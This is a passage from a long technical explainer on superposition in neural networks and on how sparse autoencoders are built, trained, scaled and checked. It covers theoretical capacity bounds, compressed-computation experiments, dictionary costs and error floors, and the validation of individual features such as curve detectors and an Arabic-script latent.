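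For example, suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation vector is (0.6, 0.8). The first two features could have produced it with values 0.6 and 0.8, which sum to 1.4, or the third could have produced it alone with the value 1. The solver picks the third, while a readout along the first feature's direction would wrongly give that feature a value of 0.6.

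If two different lists with k active features gave the same activation vector, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. Reading back the features requires that no such combination exist. The theorem uses a somewhat stronger condition, that every combination of a few directions has roughly the length it would have if the directions were orthogonal. For any one set of 2k random directions, the chance of violating this condition shrinks exponentially as m grows. The number of such sets is large, but its logarithm is only of order k log(n/k), so a number of dimensions m of that order is enough to make it unlikely that any set violates the condition. When the condition holds, the true list has the smallest sum of all the lists that give the same activation vector.

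### Reading back with one fixed readout

A neuron in the next layer takes one weighted sum of the activation vector, with the same weights for every input, so it can't search through lists. Garg and colleagues therefore separate the idea that the layer stores features as directions from the idea that a fixed linear readout can recover them. People often merge the two when they discuss the linear representation hypothesis.

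If feature j has direction dⱼ and value fⱼ, a readout with weights rᵢ returns

rᵢ · a = fᵢ(rᵢ · dᵢ) + Σ fⱼ(rᵢ · dⱼ)

where the sum covers every feature except i. The first dot product should be close to 1 and the others close to 0. Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions this takes if every readout must be within ε of the true value for every input with at most k active features. They proved that order k² log n dimensions suffice, and that at least order (k²/log k) · log(n/k) are necessary.

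The first half of the proof uses the random directions described above. If every overlap is below ε/k, then k active features can't cause an error of more than ε. Such directions exist once m reaches 4k² ln n / ε², by the coin-flip argument.

The second half of the proof must show that no choice of directions and readouts works when m is too small. The n × n table of how strongly each readout responds to each feature has a diagonal close to 1 and rank at most m. A theorem by Alon shows that a table with such a diagonal and very small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if m is too small, every group of about n/(4k) features contains a pair in which one feature's readout responds to the other feature by more than ε/k in absolute value. If each feature is drawn as a dot and each such pair is joined by a line, Turán's theorem about such networks implies that there are enough lines for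 some readout to respond this strongly to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so switching on those k features together produces an error above ε, which contradicts the requirement.

The table below compares how the bounds grow for 100 million features. The number of features, n, has to be large because the lower bound applies only when n exceeds 5k³/ε², which is 20 million for k = 100 and ε = ½.

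| Readout | Expression, without constants | k = 10 | k = 100 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse solver: sufficient | k ln(n/k) | 161 | 1,382 | 8.6 times |
| Fixed linear readout: necessary | (k²/ln k) · ln(n/k) | 700 | 30,000 | 43 times |
| Fixed linear readout: sufficient | k² ln n | 1,842 | 184,207 | 100 times |

Each of these figures has to be multiplied by a constant to give a layer width. In the coin-flip proof the constant is 4/ε², or 16 for ε = ½, which turns 1,842 into about 29,000 dimensions. The proof needs that many, but a better arrangement might need far fewer. Garg and colleagues don't specify the constant in the lower bound. Their results therefore neither guarantee nor rule out that a linear readout can recover 100 million features, ten of them active, from a layer with 4,096 dimensions.

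The sufficient width grows slowly as features are added, as long as they are rarely active. Going from one million features to 100 million raises the sufficient width for a linear readout by only a third. The width grows much faster with the number of features active at once, particularly for a linear readout.

Garg and colleagues show that nearly the same lower bound holds for on-off features even if the readout can add a bias and apply a threshold or a ReLU after the weighted sum. The toy network with two features on one axis did better only because it was allowed to fail when both were present. The bounds apply when the readout must never fail on any combination of k features, so a network that can tolerate rare errors may fit more features than the bounds permit.

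Garg and colleagues also found that feature directions can be almost parallel and still be readable. One can add the same long vector to every feature direction, and another long vector, nearly orthogonal to the first, to every readout. Each readout still responds mainly to its own feature. This only works with long vectors, because when the feature and readout vectors all have lengths close to one, each readout must point roughly along its feature's direction, and different features must be nearly orthogonal.

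### Room for features is not use of it

The bounds remove one objection to superposition, that a layer with a few thousand dimensions could not store many more features than dimensions and still allow them to be read back. They do not show that trained layers use this capacity. A layer might have room for a million features and represent only a few hundred.

The guarantees also depend on suitable directions. Random directions are suitable without careful design, but directions learned in training may not be. Even the evenly spaced triangle in the toy model fails when all three features are equally active, because their directions cancel out.

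Even when the feature directions are suitable, both kinds of readout require knowing those directions or the right readout weights. A researcher studying a trained network has only its activation vectors and must estimate the directions before reading any features back.

### Computing is harder than storing

Layers also compute new features from old ones. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes representational superposition, which compresses features so that the model can recover them later, from computational superposition, in which a layer extracts or works with more features than it has neurons.

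*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) derives limits on the second kind by counting tasks. Suppose a network design must be able to output n on-off features in any order, depending on its weights. Each of the n! possible orders needs its own setting of the weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(n!) bits, which is about 18.5 million bits for a million features. If the weights form a single m × m matrix of 8-bit numbers, m must be at least about 1,520.

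The same reasoning applies to lists of pairwise ANDs, such as "is in French and mentions a dog". In general, a network with m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m output features. Doubling the neurons roughly quadruples this limit, whereas doubling the dimensions squares the number of features a layer can store. The limit is still far larger than m, so it allows a lot of computation in superposition.

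Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that nearly reaches the limit. It computes any list of n′ ANDs without error, using on the order of √n′ · log n′ neurons, when at most two input features are active. Allowing k active features multiplies the number of neurons by a factor on the order of k · 2ᵏ · log n. For k = 10, k · 2ᵏ alone is about 10,000.

Their limit applies to designs that can perform every task in a family, and one fixed task may need fewer neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that computes all pairwise ANDs of n features at once. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs zero unless at least two of its inputs are active. To read "French and dog", one averages the neurons that receive both inputs. If French is active but dog is not, nearly all of these neurons output zero,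 because few receive another active feature.

When the inputs are themselves in superposition, this takes roughly √n neurons for a fixed error and number of active features, ignoring logarithms. If each input has its own axis, it takes only order log⁸ n neurons. For a million features, however, log⁸ n is about 25 billion before multiplying by a constant, so the result describes how the number of neurons grows with n, rather than a practical network size.

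Shi and colleagues also report a result from Hänni's group that a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of features from a layer with suitable random weights. A probe that detects "French and dog" in a trained network may therefore have found a combination that training did not specifically produce and that later layers do not use.

### The dispute over compressed computation

People chose the weights in these constructions, and it is less clear whether training finds similar solutions. Researchers have disagreed about one small test case, in which Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of 100 separate inputs, few of which were active at once. A simple solution gives 50 inputs a neuron each and ignores the others. Its average squared error per active input is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error and seemed to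 be computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different source for the advantage. The network first places the 100 inputs along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carries them past the neurons to the output. Because these random directions typically overlap by about 0.03, each output receives small leaks from the other inputs. The group showed that this is equivalent to training a plain layer on the target ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the leaks.

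When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. The advantage grew with the size of M, up to a scale of about 0.03. A network trained with leaks also fell back to the simple solution's error as soon as training continued without them. This is good evidence that the advantage depends on the leaks, although Shi and colleagues point out that the curves come from single runs. The exact mechanism is still unclear, because a solution the group built by hand from M reproduced the pattern but not the full advantage.

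Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of both papers, then tried a different loss. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. The fourth power penalises concentrated errors more heavily relative to spread-out ones. An error of 1 on one feature and none on another gives a loss of 1 in both cases, but an error of 0.7 on each gives 0.98 with squares and only 0.48 with fourth powers.

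The network again computed only half of the functions when trained on squared error, but it computed all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. Each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features, which resembles the random connections in Hänni's construction. To test this interpretation, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activity that one feature produced onto another feature's neurons. The strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested.

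They could also replace all the weights with a formula that needs only the assignment of neurons to features and three numbers. With the formula, the loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, while the best solution without shared neurons had 26 times the loss. The network returns only about 81 percent of an active feature's true value, which reduces leakage into other features. They could not fully explain why the individual weights vary or why the trained readout does slightly better than the formula.

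This is fairly strong evidence that training can find computation in superposition, at least when the loss penalises neglected features. Borobia and colleagues report a similar contrast across 400 small networks. With squared error, even the best linear readout had 19 to 32 times the minimum average interference, while with fourth-power error the interference was almost exactly at the minimum. But networks trained on a weighted squared error did share neurons in the absolute-value experiment by Elhage's group, perhaps because a ReLU at the output could remove some of the interference. Language models train on cross-entropy instead, so these results don't show which kind of solution next-token prediction favours.

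## How a sparse autoencoder searches for features, and what the search costs

Researchers studying a trained network have to estimate the feature directions and values together, using as many recorded activation vectors as the budget allows.

### Why m directions are not enough

The standard tool for finding directions in data is principal component analysis. It first picks the direction along which the activation vectors vary most. Each later pick is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. A space with m dimensions allows only m such directions, so if the layer has n features and n exceeds m, at least n − m of them can't have a component of their own. Shi and colleagues note that factor analysis and conventional independent component analysis have the same limit.

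Even the m directions it does return may not match any features. In the toy model's triangle, three features lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. If they are independent, equally common and equally strong, the activation vectors vary by the same amount in every direction. The two perpendicular directions it returns then depend on chance variation in the sample, and at most one of them can match a feature.

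The features are still visible in the data because they are sparse. If two of them seldom occur together, most of the nonzero activation vectors lie along one of three arrows, and a plot of them looks like a three-pointed star. Dictionary learning uses this sparsity to look for D directions, where D may be larger than m, such that a few of them add up to each activation vector. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) traces dictionaries with more directions than dimensions to Mallat and Zhang in 1993, and the idea of learning the directions from data to Olshausen and Field in 1996.

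Even if the directions are already known, finding the fewest that add up to a given vector is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods before choosing a sparse autoencoder, which only approximates the solution. They chose it partly because it works on very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger method might find features that the language model itself cannot access, and a sparse autoencoder's encoder is about as powerful as a layer of the model. The second reason is plausible, but Shi and colleagues point out that a later group repeated this argument without testing it.

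### Encoding and rebuilding

Researchers first choose which layer of the model to study. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, they often choose the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They expected to find abstract features there, and the residual stream is narrower than the layers of neurons, so working with it takes less computation. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI chose a point five sixths of the way through GPT-4. A dictionary covers only the part of the model that its training data came from, so it leaves out features that the model represents elsewhere.

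The researchers then run text through the model, record the activation vector a at each position and rescale the vectors to a standard average size. The encoder of the autoencoder computes one number for each of the D latents:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (a − b) + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of m learned weights, cᵢ is a learned bias and b is a constant vector that plays the part of the layer's resting state. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from the dictionary directions dᵢ:

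â = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

This reverses the toy model, which squeezed many features into a few dimensions. The autoencoder expands m numbers into D latents, and only a few of them should be active. Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to reduce

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

averaged over the recorded vectors. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which charges for activity, and the constant λ sets the price.

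The autoencoder could reduce the penalty without using fewer latents. If it halved every zᵢ and doubled the length of every dᵢ, the penalty would halve and the reconstruction would stay the same. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues keep the dictionary directions at length one, while Templeton and colleagues multiply each latent's penalty by the length of its direction.

### One vector by hand

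Suppose m = 2, D = 3 and b is zero, with the dictionary directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) from the sparse-solver example. Each encoder weight vector is five times its direction, which gives (5, 0), (0, 5) and (3, 4), and each encoder bias is −4. The activation vector is (0.6, 0.8), which the third feature produces on its own at full strength.

The three sums are 5 × 0.6 − 4 = −1, 5 × 0.8 − 4 = 0, and 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 − 4 = 1. After the ReLU, the latents are (0, 0, 1). The decoder multiplies the third direction by 1 and returns (0.6, 0.8), so the reconstruction error is zero. With λ = 0.2, the loss is therefore just the penalty, 0.2. Rebuilding the vector from the first two latents, which the sparse solver also rejected, would have given a loss of 0.28.

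The large weights and negative biases keep overlapping latents inactive. If the weights equaled the directions and there were no biases, the sums would be 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so all three latents would be active and the rebuilt vector would be (1.2, 1.6), twice as long as it should be. But the large weights and negative biases can also keep a latent inactive when its feature is present but weak. If the third feature has half its strength, the activation vector is (0.3, 0.4), the third sum is −1.5 and no latent is active, so the entire vector becomes reconstruction error.

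### Shrinkage, and other ways to pick latents

The L1 penalty also lowers the values of the latents it leaves active. If the third latent in the example returned 0.9 instead of 1, the squared error would rise from 0 to 0.01, but the penalty would fall from 0.2 to 0.18, so the loss would drop from 0.2 to 0.19. For a single latent of length one, the best output is always λ/2 below the true value. In the example, this reduces a feature at full strength by a tenth and a feature at strength 0.1 to zero.

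Researchers accept this because the sum of the activations has a slope that training can follow. The number of active latents is the quantity they care about, but it jumps when a latent switches on and is flat everywhere else, so a small change in the weights usually doesn't affect it.

Gao and colleagues measured the shrinkage by holding fixed which latents were active and searching for values that reduced reconstruction error. The new values were higher on average in autoencoders with an L1 penalty, but not in the group's own design, TopK. TopK keeps the k largest sums for each activation vector, sets the rest to zero and trains on reconstruction error alone, without the penalty. The designer can therefore set L0, the average number of active latents, directly instead of adjusting λ to reach the desired number.

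A fixed count gives a comma and a technical term the same number of latents. BatchTopK fixes only the average, by ranking sums across a batch. For a batch of 1,000 vectors and an average of 50 latents per vector, it keeps the 50,000 largest sums, so some vectors can keep more than others. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and passes any sum above it through unchanged. Ordinary slopes can't be used to train the thresholds, so McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) use estimated ones in *Gemma Scope 2*. They also choose a target for L0 and make the penalty grow with the squared distance from it.

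The table compares three of these rules on the same small dictionary. The ReLU column uses the encoder from the worked example. The other two use weights equal to the directions and no bias, with a threshold of 0.9 for JumpReLU and k = 1 for TopK.

| Features present | Activation vector | ReLU | JumpReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third at 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
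| Third at 0.95 | (0.57, 0.76) | (0, 0, 0.75) | (0, 0, 0.95) | (0, 0, 0.95) |
| Third at 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.5) |
| First and second at 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 1.4) | (0, 0, 1.4) |

In the second row, the ReLU's bias and large weights turn a 5 percent drop in the feature into a 25 percent drop in the reading. JumpReLU avoids this because it separates the decision to switch a latent on from the estimate of its value. The earlier Gated autoencoder makes the same separation with two encoder paths. According to Shi and colleagues, it needed about half as many active latents as the L1 design for the same accuracy at many sites. Most of the improvement came from better directions, and only a small part came from undoing shrinkage. In a blind comparison, however, people found its latents about as interpretable as those of the L1 design.

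All of these designs are trained to rebuild the activation vector, which is not the same as preserving the information the model uses. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by a group led by Braun, in which an ordinary autoencoder had 593 latents near one direction because activations varied so much along it. Disturbing that direction barely changed the model's output, except at the first token. The group also trained autoencoders to preserve the model's predictions after inserting the rebuilt vector. A version also trained to reconstruct activations at later layers used only two latents near that direction. But when the group trained on predictions alone, different random starts gave different latents.

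### Dead latents

Many latents stop responding during training. If a latent's sum is never positive, or never among the k largest, the latent does not contribute to the reconstruction, and training has no signal to revive it. Templeton and colleagues call a latent dead if it is inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. In the three dictionaries they trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the share of dead latents rose steeply with dictionary size.

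| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones.

Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents, pointing their encoder weights at activation vectors that the autoencoder rebuilt badly. Gao and colleagues started each latent's encoder weights parallel to its dictionary direction, so that it responded to the pattern it was supposed to rebuild. They also added a second loss, which trained the dead latents to rebuild whatever the live ones missed. With both measures, 7 percent of the latents were dead in a dictionary of 16 million, compared with up to 90 percent in their large autoencoders without countermeasures.

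The death rate measures how much of the dictionary goes unused after training. A low rate doesn't show that the live latents match features, and a latent counted as dead isn't always wasted. A latent for a property that occurs once in a billion tokens would have a 99 percent chance of never activating in the 10-million-token test.

### Choosing the width and the number of active latents

A designer can't choose the dictionary's width from reconstruction error alone, because the error tends to fall whenever latents are added. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, a dictionary with unlimited latents and a direction for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly with a single active latent, but would show nothing about the network. They also found that larger language models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error, so a width that works for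 one model may not work for another.

Shi and colleagues cite work by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in which autoencoders mixed features when L0 was too low and reached degenerate solutions when it was too high. The last row of the table of rules shows how the mixing can start. The activation vector (1, 1) comes from the first two features, but TopK can keep only one latent. It keeps the third, with the value 1.4, which gives the reconstruction (0.84, 1.12). The squared error is only 0.04 out of 2, or 2 percent, even though the active latent stands for a feature that is absent. If the first two features often occur together, training can reduce the error by turning that latent into a detector for the pair.

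At the other extreme, once L0 approaches the number of dimensions, m, rebuilding the vector becomes trivial, since any m independent directions can do it. Gao and colleagues measured the effects of raising k in GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. They checked whether single latents tracked 61 known properties, such as the language of a text, and how narrowly removing a latent affected the model's predictions. Both results improved as k rose, then got worse at k = 512, where many latents were active on a large share of the text. But explanations based on short word patterns were better with fewer active latents.

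There may be no single right L0. Shi and colleagues report that, in tests with known features, the score for how well directions match and the score for when latents are active peaked at different L0 values. Designers therefore tend to train several dictionaries and let the user choose. McDougall and colleagues, for example, offer versions with an L0 of 10 and of 100 for most of the layers they cover.

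### Training and evaluation costs

A dictionary of 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons has about 134 million encoder and decoder weights, and each training step uses most of them. According to Templeton and colleagues, the cost of training grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of steps. The figures below are as published, mostly as Shi and colleagues collected them. (The RTX 3090, A100 and H100 are Nvidia processors, in ascending order of power.)

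| Date | Work | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents for a one-layer model | 8 billion activation vectors |
| June 2024 | 16 million latents for GPT-4 | 40 billion tokens |
| 2024 | Gemma Scope: more than 400 dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models | over 20% of the compute that trained GPT-3 |
| 2024 | One dictionary for a model that plays chess or Othello | 300 million tokens, under 24 hours on one A100 |
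| 2025 | One dictionary for Gemma 2 2B in SAEBench, a standard test suite | 500 million tokens |
| 2025 | Evaluating one dictionary of 16,000 latents in SAEBench | about 110 minutes on one RTX 3090, plus 152 minutes of setup |
| 2026 | An audit of SAEBench | 500 to 650 H100-hours for evaluation, about 84 for training |

Training one small dictionary takes little compute, but covering a whole model takes many of them. Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025) covers every layer of the five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has dictionaries for three places in each layer, with two widths and two values of L0 at each place, which makes twelve per layer, or twenty-four with the versions for the chat models. Four chosen layers of each model have additional dictionaries, with widths up to a million in the residual stream.

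Dictionaries that span several layers require even more resources. McDougall and colleagues explain that, in a straightforward implementation, computation grows with the square of the number of layers, because each layer's latents help to rebuild every later layer. Code that skips inactive latents made this growth roughly linear, but the number of weights still grows with the square. In Gemma Scope 2, one such design, the cross-layer transcoder, is available only for the two smallest models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* also says that the team has given basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

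The audit also shows that differences between dictionaries can be smaller than the noise in the scores, so researchers may have to train and test the same design several times. In the audit, evaluation took at least six times as many processor hours as training.

### Why rare features dominate the cost

Common features are easy to find. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) summarizes an analysis in which Templeton and colleagues looked for latents that stood for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. How often one of these occurred in text predicted whether a dictionary had learned it.

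The training loss may explain why. If a feature has strength s and is active on a fraction p of tokens, leaving it out adds roughly ps² to the average squared error. At equal strength, a feature that occurs once in a hundred tokens adds 10,000 times as much error when left out as one that occurs once in a million. A dictionary with a limited number of latents will learn the common feature first. Giving the common feature several specialised latents may even reduce the loss more than giving the rare feature one.

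Finding features that are ten times rarer takes roughly a hundred times as much compute, if feature frequencies fall off roughly as word frequencies do. Under that assumption, the thousandth most common feature occurs a thousandth as often as the most common one. A dictionary that reaches features ten times rarer then needs ten times as many latents, and ten times as much training text for its rarest features to appear as often as the rarest did before. The compute required is proportional to the product of the two.

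Gao and colleagues measured slower growth. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed before training levelled off rose with the number of latents to the power 0.65, so ten times as many latents took about 4.5 times as many tokens and 45 times as much computation. But they judged when training had levelled off by the average loss, which rare features barely affect. They also note that the trend must eventually break down, because otherwise the number of tokens each latent learns from would shrink towards zero.

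Each additional latent also contributes less. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ranks latents by their average squared activation, which falls roughly as the rank to the power −1.03 to −1.27 in the middle of the ranking and faster at the end. In the middle, a latent ten times further down the list therefore has an average squared activation 11 to 19 times smaller. A group of ten times as many latents thus adds about 54 to 93 percent of what the previous group added, but takes many times the compute.

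Some features are too rare to find with the amount of training data now used. A person mentioned once in a billion tokens would appear about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used, but would more likely than not be absent from the 500 million tokens used to train a standard dictionary. Missing such rare features would add very little to the reconstruction error, so a dictionary can explain nearly all of the variation in a layer and still have no latent for most of the rare properties that motivated the superposition argument.

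### What larger dictionaries still miss

Templeton and colleagues report that each of their three dictionaries explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. How much the unexplained part matters to the model depends on how its effect is measured. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their 16-million-latent autoencoder. The model scored 98.2 percent on a common scale, where 0 percent is its performance with the activations set to zero and 100 percent is its performance with them unchanged. But setting a residual stream to zero damages the model so badly that almost any replacement scores well on this scale. They preferred to measure the compute needed to train an equally good language model, which was about 10 percent of the compute used to train GPT-4.

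More latents help, with sharply falling returns. Engels and colleagues studied the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, choosing those with an L0 of around 60. Their fit for the unexplained share of the variance, as Shi and colleagues give it, is

0.186 + 2.708 · D^(−0.317)

With 16,384 latents, the second term is 0.125 and the total is 0.311. With 1,048,576 latents, the second term is 0.033 and the total is 0.219. A dictionary 64 times as wide therefore lowers the unexplained share from 31 to 22 percent. If the number of training tokens grew as Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4, training the wider dictionary would take roughly 950 times as much computation. Halving the second term takes about nine times as many latents, and the first term stays the same however many latents are added.

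The floor of 18.6 percent is an extrapolation beyond the widths that anyone tested, but it has some independent support. Gao and colleagues also needed a constant term to fit their results, and their formula for GPT-4 gives a floor of about 0.19 at 60 active latents. The close agreement is probably a coincidence, since the models, layers and designs differ. In their formula, allowing more latents to be active lowers the floor only slightly, from 0.20 at k = 32 to 0.18 at k = 128.

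To find out what the missing part contains, Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error vector, a − â, from the activation vector with a linear map. A feature missing from the dictionary should leave an error that such a map can predict. If the dictionary has no latent for French, the error contains the French direction multiplied by the strength of French, and a linear map can estimate that strength if the direction doesn't overlap much with others. When a latent exists but doesn't reach its threshold, as in the half-strength example, the error depends on whether the latent is on or off, and no linear map can reproduce that dependence.

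The prediction explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error. At a fixed L0, the predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, while the rest stayed about the same size. Engels and colleagues conclude that the shrinking part contains features that the dictionary has not yet learned, and that the constant part comes mostly from errors that the autoencoder introduces. The extrapolated floor lies above this constant part, and they attribute the difference to a dense component of the activations that doesn't break down into a few directions at a time.

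They tested this account by training new autoencoders on each part of the error from a 16,384-latent dictionary. The autoencoder trained on the predictable part left 54 percent of that part unexplained, compared with 59 percent for the other part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher on automated interpretability. Both differences fit the account, though they are small. Adding either part back to the rebuilt activations also improved the model's predictions, roughly in proportion to the part's size.

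The method was also tested on artificial activations made from the dictionary's own latents plus known amounts of noise. It distinguished noise in the activations from noise in the reconstruction, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 between the estimated and true amounts. It failed when the artificial activations were built from random directions instead, so its estimates depend on a trained model's activations resembling the sums of latents in the first test. In some other layers, the supposedly constant part also shrank somewhat as the dictionaries grew.

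The error floor remains even with a better encoder. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoders with a step-by-step search for the best latents. Total error fell by only 3 to 5 percent, and the unpredictable part of it hardly changed. Wider dictionaries also have high error on the same passages of text as narrow ones, so a small dictionary's error on a passage is a good predictor of a large one's.

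The dense component could be noise. Shi and colleagues report that when Gao's group trained autoencoders on random vectors, the error scaled as the width to the power of only about −0.04, compared with −0.26 for GPT-2 small. Even a modest amount of such noise would make the curve level off. Engels and colleagues allow that part of the dense component may instead consist of features that the network does not store as single directions. A dictionary of directions would leave an error in either case, and the size of that error isn't enough to distinguish them.

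## The work of showing that one latent stands for one feature

A trained dictionary is a list of unlabeled directions. To show that one of its latents stands for Arabic script, researchers have to find out what activates the latent, which Arabic text fails to activate it, and whether the network's output depends on it. Researchers faced the same questions about neurons before sparse autoencoders came into use, and answering them for one family of ten neurons took months.

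### Ten neurons that detect curves

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1, the image network that also has the neuron for cats and cars. Each seemed to respond to curves at a particular orientation. The researchers split this impression into four claims: that the neurons respond to the curves themselves and not to something that accompanies them, that the curve's colour, texture and radius matter little, that the neurons have no other function, and that together they cover every orientation.

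Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the group rewarded variety. This is good evidence against a second meaning when a neuron is strongly active, but the neuron could still respond weakly to something else. To check, the group looked at ordinary images across the whole activation range of one neuron, 3b:379, which is active in about 11 percent of cases. Many of the images that activated it most strongly showed clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. The group traced its activity back to the neurons that feed it and found that the curves in the images were responsible.

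One member of the group then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. Strong responses nearly always came from curves, but strong responses are rare, and many weaker ones came from images without an obvious curve. Weighted by strength, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 percent of the neuron's activity. The group attributes the rest to noisy images and labelling errors. After hundreds of curves, the labeller was seeing afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. Tracing revealed faint curves in many of the disputed images, which makes the group's explanation plausible, but that explanation also makes the human labels the least reliable part of the evidence.

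The group drew its own curves so that it could vary one property at a time. Some drawings raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average, and colour made little difference. The neuron also responded to corners, and its response grew as the group rounded the corner into an arc. The drawings also exposed a flaw, because barely visible changes to a curve could shift the response by several standard deviations.

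Cammarata and colleagues had planned a week for the project, but it took months. They say that they understood the basics at first glance and spent the rest of the time on closer study. *Curve Circuits* (2021), a follow-up, even built artificial curve neurons by hand, and their responses approximated those of the natural ones. Nobody can do this for each of the roughly 12 million live latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

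### What switches the Arabic latent on

Bricken and colleagues ran a similar set of checks on latent 3450 in a dictionary of 4,096 latents for their 512-neuron layer. It seemed to respond to Arabic script, which Farsi and Urdu also use. Script is a convenient property to test because its characters occupy known blocks of Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. The group could therefore score tokens with a formula instead of sorting them by hand:

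score = log( P(token | Arabic script) / P(token) )

The score is positive if a token is more common in Arabic script than in the dataset as a whole.

To test specificity, the group measured what share of the tokens that activate the latent are in Arabic script. The share was 81 percent, about 620 times the 0.13 percent among all tokens. The share rises with the strength of the activation, from 25 percent when the latent is barely active to 98 percent when its value is above 5. Strong activations matter most, because in a one-layer model a latent's effect on the output is nearly proportional to its value. Weak activations may still be informative, because a latent whose direction is slightly off from the feature's would make errors mainly at low values.

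The latent did less well on sensitivity, the share of Arabic-script tokens that activate it. In a random sample of text, it was inactive at all five occurrences of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where another latent was active instead. The model also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. Latent 3450 responds only to the last token of a split character, and yet another latent responds to the first.

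Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent and the score was 0.74. For two rare yes-or-no signals, the correlation is roughly the square root of the product of specificity and sensitivity. With a specificity of 0.81, sensitivity would be about 0.74²/0.81, or 0.68. This is only a rough estimate because the real signals vary in strength, but it suggests that the latent is off for about a third of Arabic-script tokens.

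Sensitivity is the weakest of the checks. Bricken and colleagues care more about specificity, which makes sense for their purpose because a polysemantic unit would fail that check. But someone who used latent 3450 as a detector would miss a lot of Arabic. A more accurate label would be "last token of an Arabic-script character, except in 'al-'", a property no one would have listed beforehand.

The group examined three other latents closely, using formulas for DNA sequences, Hebrew script and base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits).

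| Latent | Correlation with formula | A source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | the formula rejects DNA sequences that contain spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | other latents cover "al-" and the first token of split characters |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | another latent probably covers the first token of split characters |
| Base64 | 0.38 | the formula accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent |

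A low correlation can therefore result from an inaccurate formula. The group also chose these four because they were easy to check. A latent that responds to text about fantasy games has no simple formula to compare it with.

### What happens when the latent changes

A sparse autoencoder learns only from activation vectors, so its latents could reflect patterns in the text that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses latent 3450, Bricken and colleagues first multiplied its direction by the weights from the layer to the output. This gives the latent's approximate effect on the probability of every possible next token. Most effects were near zero, but the latent made a small, separate group of tokens more likely, mainly pieces of Arabic script.

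They then ran text through the model, subtracted the latent's contribution from the activation vectors and let the model finish its computation. Its predictions of Arabic-script tokens got worse. In the examples they show, the only predictions that improved were of punctuation that other scripts also use. Finally, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value. The model's continuation changed in line with the Arabic interpretation.

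This is stronger evidence than the match with the formula, because the dictionary's training never involved the output weights. It is also easier to obtain in a model with one layer. In a deeper model, a latent's effect passes through many later computations, and a latent with a large effect on one task may have other effects that nobody measured. For example, Shi and colleagues report in an Anthropic update of November 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions without error. When they added a harmful intent to the questions, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, and pushing a single refusal latent in the negative direction raised it to 93 percent. They didn't test broadly what else the intervention changed.

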